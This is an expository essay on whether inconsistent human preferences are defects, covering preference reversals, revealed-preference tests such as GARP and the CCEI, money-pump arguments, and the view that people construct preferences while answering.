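# Constructed Preferences and Whether Human Inconsistency Is a Defect

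## What consistent choice requires

Economists and decision theorists call a set of choices consistent when it follows a stated rule, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have found that people often break such rules. Many researchers treat these violations as errors. Others doubt that they are, partly because preferences may be constructed, meaning that a person forms them while answering a question instead of consulting a ranking already in mind. If people form many of their preferences this way, the rules may describe a ranking that people never had.

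A standard example uses two gambles. The safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. They pay almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85 a play. Many people who would rather play the safe bet nevertheless ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Choosing one gamble while putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

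The gambles come from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), which set the stakes in points that players later exchanged for money. In their largest experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six similar pairs and then priced every bet, with no real stakes. In 42.5% of cases a student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and the opposite reversal occurred in 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that carelessness alone would have produced the two reversals about equally often. The imbalance appeared again, at 32% and 5%, when 14 other students played for money after long instructions and with two chances to revise each answer. The researchers attributed it to people attending more to the prize when they set a price than when they choose.

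### The rules

Completeness requires that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music, and would not call them equally good either, breaks this rule.

Transitivity, the rule about A, B and C above, requires someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa to prefer tea to cocoa. If they prefer cocoa to tea instead, they have a preference cycle. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, include both rules in their definition of a preference relation, so by that definition a person whose rankings form a cycle has no preference relation.

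Independence applies to gambles. It requires a person who prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to one that gives B with the same probability, and C otherwise. So someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. If the coin lands on water, she gets the same drink either way, and if it does not, she would rather have tea. The sure-thing principle extends this to choices with no stated probabilities, by requiring a person who compares two actions to ignore the circumstances in which both lead to the same result.

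Contraction consistency, or property alpha, requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. A diner who picks the fish from fish, steak and pasta should not switch to the steak on hearing that the pasta has run out.

The remaining two rules concern how the question is asked rather than the options themselves. Slovic (1995) presents them in *The Construction of Preference* as two parts of one principle, invariance. Description invariance requires a preference to stay the same however the options are worded, so a patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate should also accept it when the surgeon describes a 10% death rate. Procedure invariance requires equivalent ways of asking for a preference, such as choosing between options and pricing them, to produce the same ranking.

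The reversal with the two gambles violates procedure invariance, transitivity, or both. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. If each price is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity: the safe bet beats the long shot, the long shot equals $5, $5 beats $3, and $3 equals the safe bet. If her prices don't match what the bets are worth to her in a choice, procedure invariance has failed. The reversal alone doesn't show which rule is broken, so finding out takes a further experiment.

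These requirements are all formal relations among a person's answers. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) list several of them alongside rules of logic and probability that psychologists have used as standards of rationality, and point out that none of these standards depends on the person's practical goals. An observer can check whether someone has violated a standard without knowing whether that person is rich, healthy or content with the result.

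### Utility functions

The rules matter to economists largely because they make it possible to describe a person's preferences with a utility function. This function gives every option a number, so that the person prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. If the set of options is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a function exists, because the options can be put in order and numbered from the bottom up. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so the size of the gaps between them means nothing. A preference cycle among three options, A, B and C, makes the numbering impossible, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

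An option's number must also stay the same whatever the menu or the wording of the question, which is why there are rules about both. If the fish has the highest number on a long menu, it still has the highest number when other dishes are removed. If its number changed with the wording of the question, there would be no single function to maximise. Slovic therefore says that preferences without invariance cannot be represented as the maximisation of utility.

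Consistent choice between gambles requires stronger rules, because it matters how much better one outcome is than another. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which rules are needed. *Revealed Rationality*, a paper by the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) about testing AI systems against theorems of this kind, lists them as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person's preferences over gambles obey all four rules if and only if the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

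To apply this construction to the two gambles, we assign the best outcome, winning $16, a utility of 1 and the worst, losing $1.50, a utility of 0. By continuity, the chooser finds each outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. If she finds $4 for certain as good as a 50% chance of the best outcome, and losing $1 as good as a 5% chance, their utilities are 0.5 and 0.05. By independence, she can substitute these equivalent gambles for the outcomes of the safe bet, which makes it as good as a 35/36 × 0.5 + 1/36 × 0.05, or about 49%, chance of the best outcome. The long shot offers an 11/36 chance, or about 31%, so she should choose the safe bet.

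She should also ask more for the bet she prefers. Her lowest selling price for a bet is the sum she values exactly as much as the bet, so the better bet needs the larger sum. Someone with a greater taste for risk would have different utilities and might choose the long shot, but she would then price the long shot higher as well. No set of utilities would lead someone to choose one bet and set a higher selling price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic note an exception for buying prices. A buyer pays whether she wins or loses, which lowers every outcome, and for some utility functions this can reverse the order of the prices. Yet they found more of the predicted reversals with selling prices, where reversals are inconsistent with the theory, than with buying prices.

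The theorem does not imply that anyone calculates utilities, and it does not restrict what a person may want. Andrews stresses that someone can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible aims.

### Testing purchases: GARP and the CCEI

A researcher can look for inconsistency in what people buy without asking them to rank anything. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the basket they bought, and a strict preference if the other cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of these preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference.

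A shopper spends 10 each day on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8 on Monday, leaving her money for more fruit, so by buying Monday's basket instead she revealed a strict preference for it. But Monday's basket would also have cost only 8 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning she strictly preferred Tuesday's, and the two purchases conflict. If she had bought 3 apples and 4 pears on Monday and 4 apples and 3 pears on Tuesday, each basket would have cost 11 on the other day, more than she had to spend, and the purchases would not conflict.

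The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies for data of this sort. If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, there is a utility function, rising with the quantity of every good, that all of her purchases maximise. If they violate it, there is none. Dziewulski and colleagues set out an equivalent test in which one tries to find a utility level u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day. No basket's utility may exceed that of the basket bought on a given day by more than λ times the extra it would have cost that day. In the shopper's case each basket would have cost 2 less than the one she bought, so the test demands:

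- u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 2λ(Monday)
- u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday)

Each basket would have to be worth less than the other, so no such numbers exist.

GARP is pass or fail, and most people who make enough choices will fail somewhere. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) grades the failure on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute it, one shrinks the budgets for purposes of comparison: a basket counts as one the shopper turned down only if it cost no more than some fraction e of what she spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the conflict goes away. With e at 0.9 the shopper's budgets shrink to 9, a basket costing 8 is still strictly cheaper, and the conflict remains. At 0.8 they shrink to 8. Each basket is then only just affordable on the other day, neither preference is strict any longer, and the violation is gone. Her CCEI is 0.8. (Andrews notes a quirk at the top of the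 scale. When a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the one bought, the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails.)

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets to divide between two accounts, one of which would be picked at random to pay out. Their CCEI averaged 0.881, compared with 0.954 for an earlier group of Berkeley students and staff who faced 50 budgets.

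A shopper's CCEI can understate the share of her money that she wastes. Many papers read a score of 0.8 as 20% waste, which is right in the example, where swapping her two baskets between the days would have cost 16 instead of 20. But the example is symmetrical. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 in which the same swap saves 35%. The index depends on the link in a cycle that is easiest to break, and the remaining links can be much worse. He also describes two consumers who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both score 0.8, so the index doesn't reflect that Alice's tastes are more stable.

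*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that the CCEI has a clear meaning as cost efficiency. A score of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the shopper could never have done better while spending less than 80% of what she spent. Echenique accepts this reading and recommends it over describing the score as a measure of waste. It is a much weaker claim than saying she wasted a fifth of her money, because the utility function is chosen to make her look as efficient as possible.

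A high score doesn't mean that someone chose well either. A person in the Dutch experiment who put everything into the same account every time would score a perfect 1, even though this often meant buying the more expensive of two accounts that were equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues therefore treat consistency with GARP as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions.

### Three senses of "defect"

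Someone who calls a breach of these rules a defect may mean that it leaves the chooser with less of what she herself wants. The usual argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves her with less than she started with. Whether she loses anything in practice depends on her circumstances as well as her preferences, since somebody has to offer the trades.

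Another charge is that inconsistent choices are mistakes, which the chooser would disown on reflection as she would an error in adding up a bill. Some surely are. Choi and colleagues mention people who miscalculate a payoff or fail to carry out the choice they intended. Since a mistake may do no harm, the evidence that counts is what people do once they have seen the conflict.

The woman who chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot may also be criticized for lacking the stable preferences the rules describe. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist at all if different ways of asking produce different orderings. The woman may have had no ranking of the two bets to misreport. Calling her inconsistent does not settle whether lacking such a ranking is bad.

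Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, which fits the idea that their reversals were slips. Three gave way only after the interviewer described a money pump that would take their points, so they seem to have been persuaded by the prospect of loss. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. One participant conceded that he chose and priced by "two different models" and said he would not change them. The sample was very small, and the interviewer pressed harder the longer people held out, so some of those who gave way may simply have been obliging.

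Choi and colleagues point out that a person's purchases can violate GARP because something the experimenter left out, such as the reference point against which she judges gains and losses, changed between choices. Her tastes may be stable once that factor is included, so it is unclear whether she broke a rule or the experimenter described her options too coarsely. This problem affects all three charges.

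## The case that inconsistency is a defect

Psychologists who documented violations of these rules often kept the rules as their standard. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that rewording a question could change people's choices. That same year, they wrote of "general agreement" that rational choices should meet elementary requirements of consistency and coherence. Arkes and colleagues, who reject this standard, quote that remark. They also quote a 1999 book by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, who think it a mistake to judge a decision by how things turn out. A gambler who takes a terrible bet and wins has still decided badly, and on this view the decision is bad because it does not fit with the gambler's other judgments.

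Defenders of consistency as a standard give two main reasons for it. Other people can lead an inconsistent chooser into a sure loss, and she will usually want to correct herself once she notices that her choices conflict.

### The money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) illustrates the sure loss with a story credited to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. the choice of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, because each time the prestige of the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Each reason sounds sensible,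 but together the three preferences form a cycle.

Suppose Mr. S. starts with the assistant professorship.

1. The department head offers him the associate professorship for a small consideration. Mr. S. prefers it, so he pays $25.
2. The department head offers the full professorship on the same terms, and Mr. S. pays another $25.
3. As Mr. S. turns to leave, the department head remarks that he would rather be an assistant professor, and that this too can be arranged.

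If Mr. S. pays a third time, he has the job he started with and $75 less. His preferences have not changed, so the department head can begin again.

Davidson and colleagues precede this argument with another that doesn't involve money. They define a choice as rational if the chooser prefers no other available option to the one chosen. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice among the three jobs, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. But the argument depends on that definition, and decision theorists have proposed a more lenient rule, which allows a chooser to take an option unless some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. Under this rule, Mr. S. may take any of the three jobs. The bribes are harder to explain away, because he ends up with less money and gets nothing in return.

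A trader can exploit a preference reversal in much the same way. The woman who would choose the safe bet over the long shot nevertheless prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. Arkes and colleagues work through the trades for someone in her position who starts with $2. She buys the long shot at her own price of $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. She swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then sells the safe bet at her own price of $3, which clears the debt. She ends up with no bet and no money, so she has lost $2.

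The first trade assumes that she would pay as much to buy the long shot as she would ask to sell it, and many people would not. But if she already owns the long shot, the trader can skip that step. The swap and the sale then leave her with $3 in place of a bet she said she would not sell for less than $5.

### Savage's correction

The statistician Leonard Savage is the most famous example of someone correcting his own inconsistency. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage was in Paris in May 1952 to present his theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which includes an axiom based on the sure-thing principle. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose one imaginary gamble from each of two pairs, and Savage's choices broke the axiom.

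A common version of the gambles uses prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Each gamble can be pictured as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, from which someone draws one at random:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |

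Savage, like many people, chose gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3. Gamble 1 makes the chooser a millionaire for certain, while gamble 4 offers five times the prize of gamble 3 for almost the same chance of winning. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so the sure-thing principle requires the chooser to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should therefore prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

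Savage reconsidered and changed his second answer, writing in 1954 that he still felt drawn to his original choices but had "corrected an error" in reversing one of them. He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong. He showed how they can be wrong in another sense with an example quoted in The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010). A customer about to pay $2,134.56 for a car considers adding a radio, which would raise the bill to $2,228.41, because the extra cost seems so small. Then he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 to put a radio in a car he already owned, and sees that he has made a mistake.

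Kahneman and Tversky expected most people to react as Savage did. In the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose between gambles, they wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them, but often have no chance to discover them. In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa turned this into a test, under which behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed.

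By Gilboa's test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but the same answers would not be irrational for someone who heard the same analysis and was unmoved by it. Nor would the test count as irrational the two students who refused to give up their reversals when Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed them. Savage was an unusual subject, since he had come to Paris to defend the axiom that his answers violated.

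Noticing a conflict does not show which answer to change, either. Savage could have satisfied his axiom just as well by switching to gamble 2 in the first pair. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about cycles. If someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, she must change at least one choice to make her preferences transitive, but the cycle does not show which.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a money pump to try to show that Savage's original preferences are irrational even if the person who has them doesn't want to revise them. In a simplified version, a woman will receive gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, she may pay $100 to exchange gamble 3 for gamble 4, or gamble 2 for gamble 1. If she shares Savage's original preferences, and they are strong enough to be worth $100 to her, she will pay whichever way the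 coin lands.

Before the toss, though, the exchanges don't change her chances. Whether the coin decides between gambles 3 and 2 or between gambles 4 and 1, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She can foresee that she will spend $100 for no improvement, so if someone offers to cancel the exchanges for $50, she should accept. She has then paid $50 for a prospect she could have kept for nothing by declining every offer.

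### Choosers who see it coming

Mr. S. loses his $75 because he considers each offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who foresees the later offers can turn one down and stop the money pump.

Mr. S. can decide which offer to refuse by backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last step and reasoning back to the first. At the third offer, he would pay to become an assistant professor again. Accepting the second offer would therefore return him to his original job $75 poorer, and he would rather be an associate professor $25 poorer. So he will refuse the second offer, and knowing this, he can safely accept the first. He pays $25 for a job he prefers to his original one, and the department head gets nothing more.

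Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump. He also requires that the victim know the whole scheme in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a scheme that uses a persistent exploiter and works even on a chooser who knows all of it and thinks ahead. In Gustafsson's version, the exploiter repeats a refused offer, up to a limit of three offers in total, and a victim who reasons by backward induction accepts every one.

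In this version, the victim predicts her later choices by backward induction, so she must assume that she would keep choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. It is hard to see why she should assume this. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), by Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, avoids the problem with a money pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading.

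Suppose that Mr. S. now holds the full professorship and the department head tells him in advance about three offers. They will come one at a time until he accepts one.

1. Mr. S. may pay $25 to keep the full professorship.
2. He may exchange it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. He may exchange it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. Declining the second offer would therefore leave him an assistant professor, and he would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept the second offer. This means that declining the first offer would leave him an associate professor. He would rather pay $25 to stay a full professor, so he pays, even though he already had that job and could have kept it for free by declining all three offers.

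A longer series of offers can increase the payment. Gustafsson describes a version in which the victim pays more than $1,000,000, provided that small changes in the amounts of money attached to the options don't alter her preferences among them.

Gustafsson accepts that the payment is sensible. Mr. S. knows that he would not in fact say no three times, so paying $25 is his least bad option. But Gustafsson says that the only reason Mr. S. cannot count on himself to keep the professorship is that his preferences run in a circle. His argument is directed at the preferences that lead to the payment.

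Critics also say that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers could exploit anybody. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering a woman more money. She may stop whenever she likes and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer without end, she must give it all back and pay a little extra. Since she prefers more money to less, it seems she should accept each time, and nobody thinks that preference irrational. Gustafsson replies that if rationality required her to accept every offer, she could foresee the loss and would decline the first one, so rationality cannot require that. She may still have to pass up a sure gain by stopping at some point, so he counts it as a sign of irrationality to pay for what one could have kept for free, but not to miss an available profit.

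### Keeping to a plan

Mr. S. could also save his $25 by deciding at the start to decline all three offers, and then doing so. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, known as resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser carries out his plan even when he would have chosen differently without it.

Gustafsson argues that if Mr. S. still prefers, all things considered, to become an assistant professor when the third offer arrives, he can stick to his plan only by choosing against that preference. If making the plan changed his mind, so that he now prefers to remain a full professor, he avoids the money pump only because his preferences are no longer cyclic, which is what his critics wanted. He might also care about sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson finds this unreasonable because the plan was meant to keep him from paying $25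 for nothing, and by the third offer he is no longer at risk of doing so.

These replies assume that only the outcomes a person can still reach should affect what she chooses now. Gustafsson calls this principle decision-tree separability, and supporters of resolute choice reject it. They can point out that Mr. S. ends up with the full professorship either way, but keeps all his money if he is resolute and loses $25 if he follows backward induction. The money-pump argument cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes that choices should be evaluated one at a time, while a resolute chooser evaluates the plan as a whole.

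A subtler defence redescribes the outcomes. Mr. S. might say that he generally prefers paying $25 for the full professorship to being an associate professor, but not when he could have had the full professorship for nothing. If having had that chance makes the outcome a different one, he can refuse the first offer without contradicting himself. Davidson and colleagues protect transitivity in a similar way. If an option's value changes over time, they count the option today and the option tomorrow as different options.

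If options could be redescribed without limit, no series of choices could violate transitivity, because one could always find a difference between the option taken on one occasion and the option refused on another. Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. He thinks rationality requires indifference between having a thing and having it after missing a chance to get it for less, because the missed chance is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this is a substantive claim about what a rational person may care about. Decision theorists usually present the rules of consistency as purely formal, but on this account, deciding whether someone has violated transitivity requires a judgment about which desires are reasonable.

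Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, question the link between exploitation and inconsistency more generally. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement called maximal opportunism, which, as the name suggests, concerns taking the gains on offer. They then show that a person can meet both conditions, and so be safe from money pumps, while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to derive ordered preferences that obey the sure-thing principle, and a sceptic can ask why a rational person must accept those.

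### Options that cannot be ranked

The case is weaker against people whose preferences are incomplete. Davidson and colleagues themselves doubted that everyone must be able to say whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and they applied the completeness rule only within a set of options that a person can compare.

Suppose a woman has job offers from a law firm and an orchestra and prefers neither to the other. If she is indifferent, any small improvement to one offer would settle the matter, so she would take the law job if the firm added a $500 bonus. But she may still have no preference even with the bonus. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Making either option slightly better or worse does not close it.

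Suppose she holds the law offer with the bonus. An exploiter offers to trade her the orchestra job for it, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the law job. He then offers her the law job without the bonus in exchange for the orchestra job. She may accept again, since she doesn't prefer the orchestra job, and she would then have the law job she started with but $500 less.

Her preferences allowed both exchanges but did not require either. She can protect herself by never accepting an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. After giving up the law job with the bonus, she will refuse the law job without it and stay with the orchestra. She does not prefer the law job to the orchestra, so she gives up nothing she wants by following this policy. Mr. S. has no such policy, because at the third offer he would have to refuse a job he prefers.

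Gustafsson agrees that this pump is a poor way to exploit someone, since the exploiter may only end up trading one job for another. He builds a stronger pump on the cautious principle that a person should not decline an option if declining might leave her with something worse and could not lead to anything she prefers. The woman again has the law job with its bonus, and the dealing ends once she accepts any offer.

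1. She may pay $100 to keep the law job.
2. She may pay $200 to keep it.
3. She may exchange it for the orchestra job.
4. She may exchange it for the orchestra job at slightly lower pay.

At the fourth offer she might accept or decline. Declining the third offer could leave her with the lower-paid orchestra job, and it could not get her anything she prefers to the better-paid one, so if she is cautious, she will accept the third. At the second offer she is then choosing between the orchestra job and the law job with $200 gone. She prefers neither, so again she might accept or decline. Declining the first offer could cost her $200 and could not lead to anything she prefers to paying $100. If she is cautious, she will pay, and lose $100 that she could have kept.

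The same policy protects her here too. If she knows that she will never take the lower-paid orchestra job after turning down the better-paid one, she can decline all four offers and keep both the law job and her money. Gustafsson answers that she would do nothing irrational by abandoning the policy at the fourth offer, because by then she no longer has a reason for it. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the chooser actually does later. But she needs only to be allowed to keep to the policy, and nothing at the fourth offer gives her a reason to break it. Once she is confident that she will keep to it, it is hard to see what she would be guarding against by being cautious.

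Gustafsson also lists more assumptions behind his argument against incomplete preferences (ten) than behind his argument against preference cycles (six). He then relies on completeness to argue for the versions of transitivity, independence and continuity that expected utility theory needs. If a rational person may have preferential gaps, the money pump against Mr. S. still works, but it does not follow that she must maximise expected utility.

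Gustafsson considers a person's preferences complete if she would arrive at a ranking whenever she compared two options, even if she doesn't carry a ranking of every pair in her head. He compares her to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing a list of sums. So a preference that someone forms only when asked can satisfy completeness. The woman with the two bets has a different problem, which is that her two ways of working out a ranking, choosing and pricing, give different answers.

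### From possible loss to irrationality

Gustafsson argues from a possible loss to irrationality by relying on the principle that if a combination of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation. His reason is that whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of her circumstances. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet these sequences of offers, or that preference cycles tend to have bad effects.

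Someone who rejects that principle can still accept the rest of the argument against Mr. S., but can conclude only that his preferences expose him to loss if he meets certain offers in a certain order and decides on each one separately. How much that matters depends on how often people make such offers. Experimenters have made them in laboratories, but how often people make them elsewhere is an empirical question. In a university where department heads do not take bribes, his cyclical preferences may never cost him anything.

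## The view that preferences are made in answering

Mr. S. can say which job he prefers in every pair, and the department head profits from his answers, but the woman with the two bets may have no such settled preferences. She chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot. Calling this a mistake assumes that at least one of her answers misstates what she wants. Slovic argues that people construct many of their preferences as they answer, so there is often no existing preference to misstate.

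Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated this view in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them. If preferences worked this way, they would exist whether or not anyone measured them, as body temperature does, and people might report them with some bias. The second says he calls pitches as they are. In that case, people would know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler thought the third umpire's view best fit the research on preference reversals.

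A nurse who takes a patient's temperature twice in a minute and gets two different readings knows that at least one is wrong. If preferences are made in answering, the woman's choice and her price still conflict, but neither is a wrong reading of a preference she already had. A trader could still use the conflict to take her money, so this view does not answer the money pump argument, but it does weaken the charge that she is mistaken about her own preferences.

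### Attempts to explain reversals away

Reversals would tell us little about preferences if they came only from boredom or confusion in the laboratory. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported a version of their experiment run on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safer bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the long shot offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them asked a higher price for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87%, so a gambler's choice barely helped predict which bet they would price higher.

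The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws that would make preference reversals irrelevant to economic theory. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly. Grether and Plott used special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the questions, and allowed people to say they were indifferent. They also tested whether people were bargaining when they named a price, and had economists run the study. To their surprise, the reversals persisted.

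In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the prizes and still found many reversals. That same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less common. Reversals eventually disappeared in laboratory markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and some economists take this as a sign that people can discover what they prefer.

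### Mispricing or cycles

A reversal can mean that a person's preferences form a cycle or that her prices don't match her choices. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two by adding a sum of money to the comparison. The woman who chose the safe bet priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter can offer her $3.50, which lies between her prices, as an alternative to each bet. Her answers then show where the conflict lies:

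| Long shot or $3.50? | Safe bet or $3.50? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $3.50 | Preference cycle |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | Long shot overpriced |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced |
| $3.50 | Safe bet | Both mispriced |

In the first row, her choices agree with both prices, but she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $3.50, and $3.50 to the safe bet. In the second row, her choices are transitive, but she has asked $5 for a bet that she would give up for $3.50.

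Participants in this experiment reversed their preferences 40–50% of the time, which is the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. These results were a problem for economists who had explained reversals as cycles, for instance by anticipated regret. They did not show that people's choices are more genuine than their prices. Slovic points out that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch, and one could equally say that people undervalue the long shot when they choose.

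### Why the question changes the answer

One possible reason people overprice the long shot is that they pay more attention to dollars when they have to answer in dollars. Psychologists call this scale compatibility. A person asked to price a bet may start from the prize and adjust downward for the chance of losing. She starts at $16 for the long shot and $4 for the safe bet, and if she adjusts too little, she prices the long shot higher. Choosing between the bets doesn't require her to name a sum of money, so the size of the prize has less influence.

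Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this explanation in 1990 by replacing some of the cash prizes with non-cash ones, such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Those prizes were no longer in the same units as the prices, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Compatibility also leads to reversals when there is no gamble. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman compared a payment of $1,600 in a year and a half with one of $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they asked for a larger immediate sum in exchange for the later one. So a poor grasp of probability cannot be the only cause of reversals.

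The 24% of reversals that remained with non-cash prizes suggest that compatibility is not the whole explanation. Another part may be the prominence effect, in which people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose than when they set two options equal. Slovic found signs of this in 1975, when he asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and home run totals, until the two were equally good. When they later chose between the matched options, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute.

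Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) showed how large the effect can be with two road safety programmes. One would save more lives, but it cost $55 million in total and more per life saved than the other. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers inferred that anyone who filled in a cost below $55 million for the programme that saved more lives would reject it at $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured that programme.

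Tversky and colleagues explained the difference with a model called contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. Suppose the more expensive programme scores 9 out of 10 for lives and 2 for cost, while the cheaper one scores 4 and 8. If a person choosing between them gives lives a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, the expensive programme wins by 6.9 to 5.2. If she gives lives a weight of only 0.4 and cost 0.6 when filling in a missing number, the cheaper programme wins by 6.4 to 4.8, so no single pair of weights produces both answers.

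People may favour the more important attribute when they choose because it gives them a reason they can defend. "It saves more lives" is easier to justify than an exact rate of exchange between lives and money. Irwin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1993 when they asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. Participants tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference.

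Slovic notes that a pan balance and a sliding scale show the same object to be heavier, because the objects have weights before anyone weighs them. But people often rank two options differently when they choose between them than when they price them. They could still have a prior preference that both methods distort, but anyone who holds this view has to explain which method distorts it less.

### What people remember

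Experiments with bets give people all the information they need, but a person pricing her own house has to recall what she knows about it. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson suggest that people form a preference by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory, usually without noticing. An owner setting a selling price recalls the house's good points before its drawbacks, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks.

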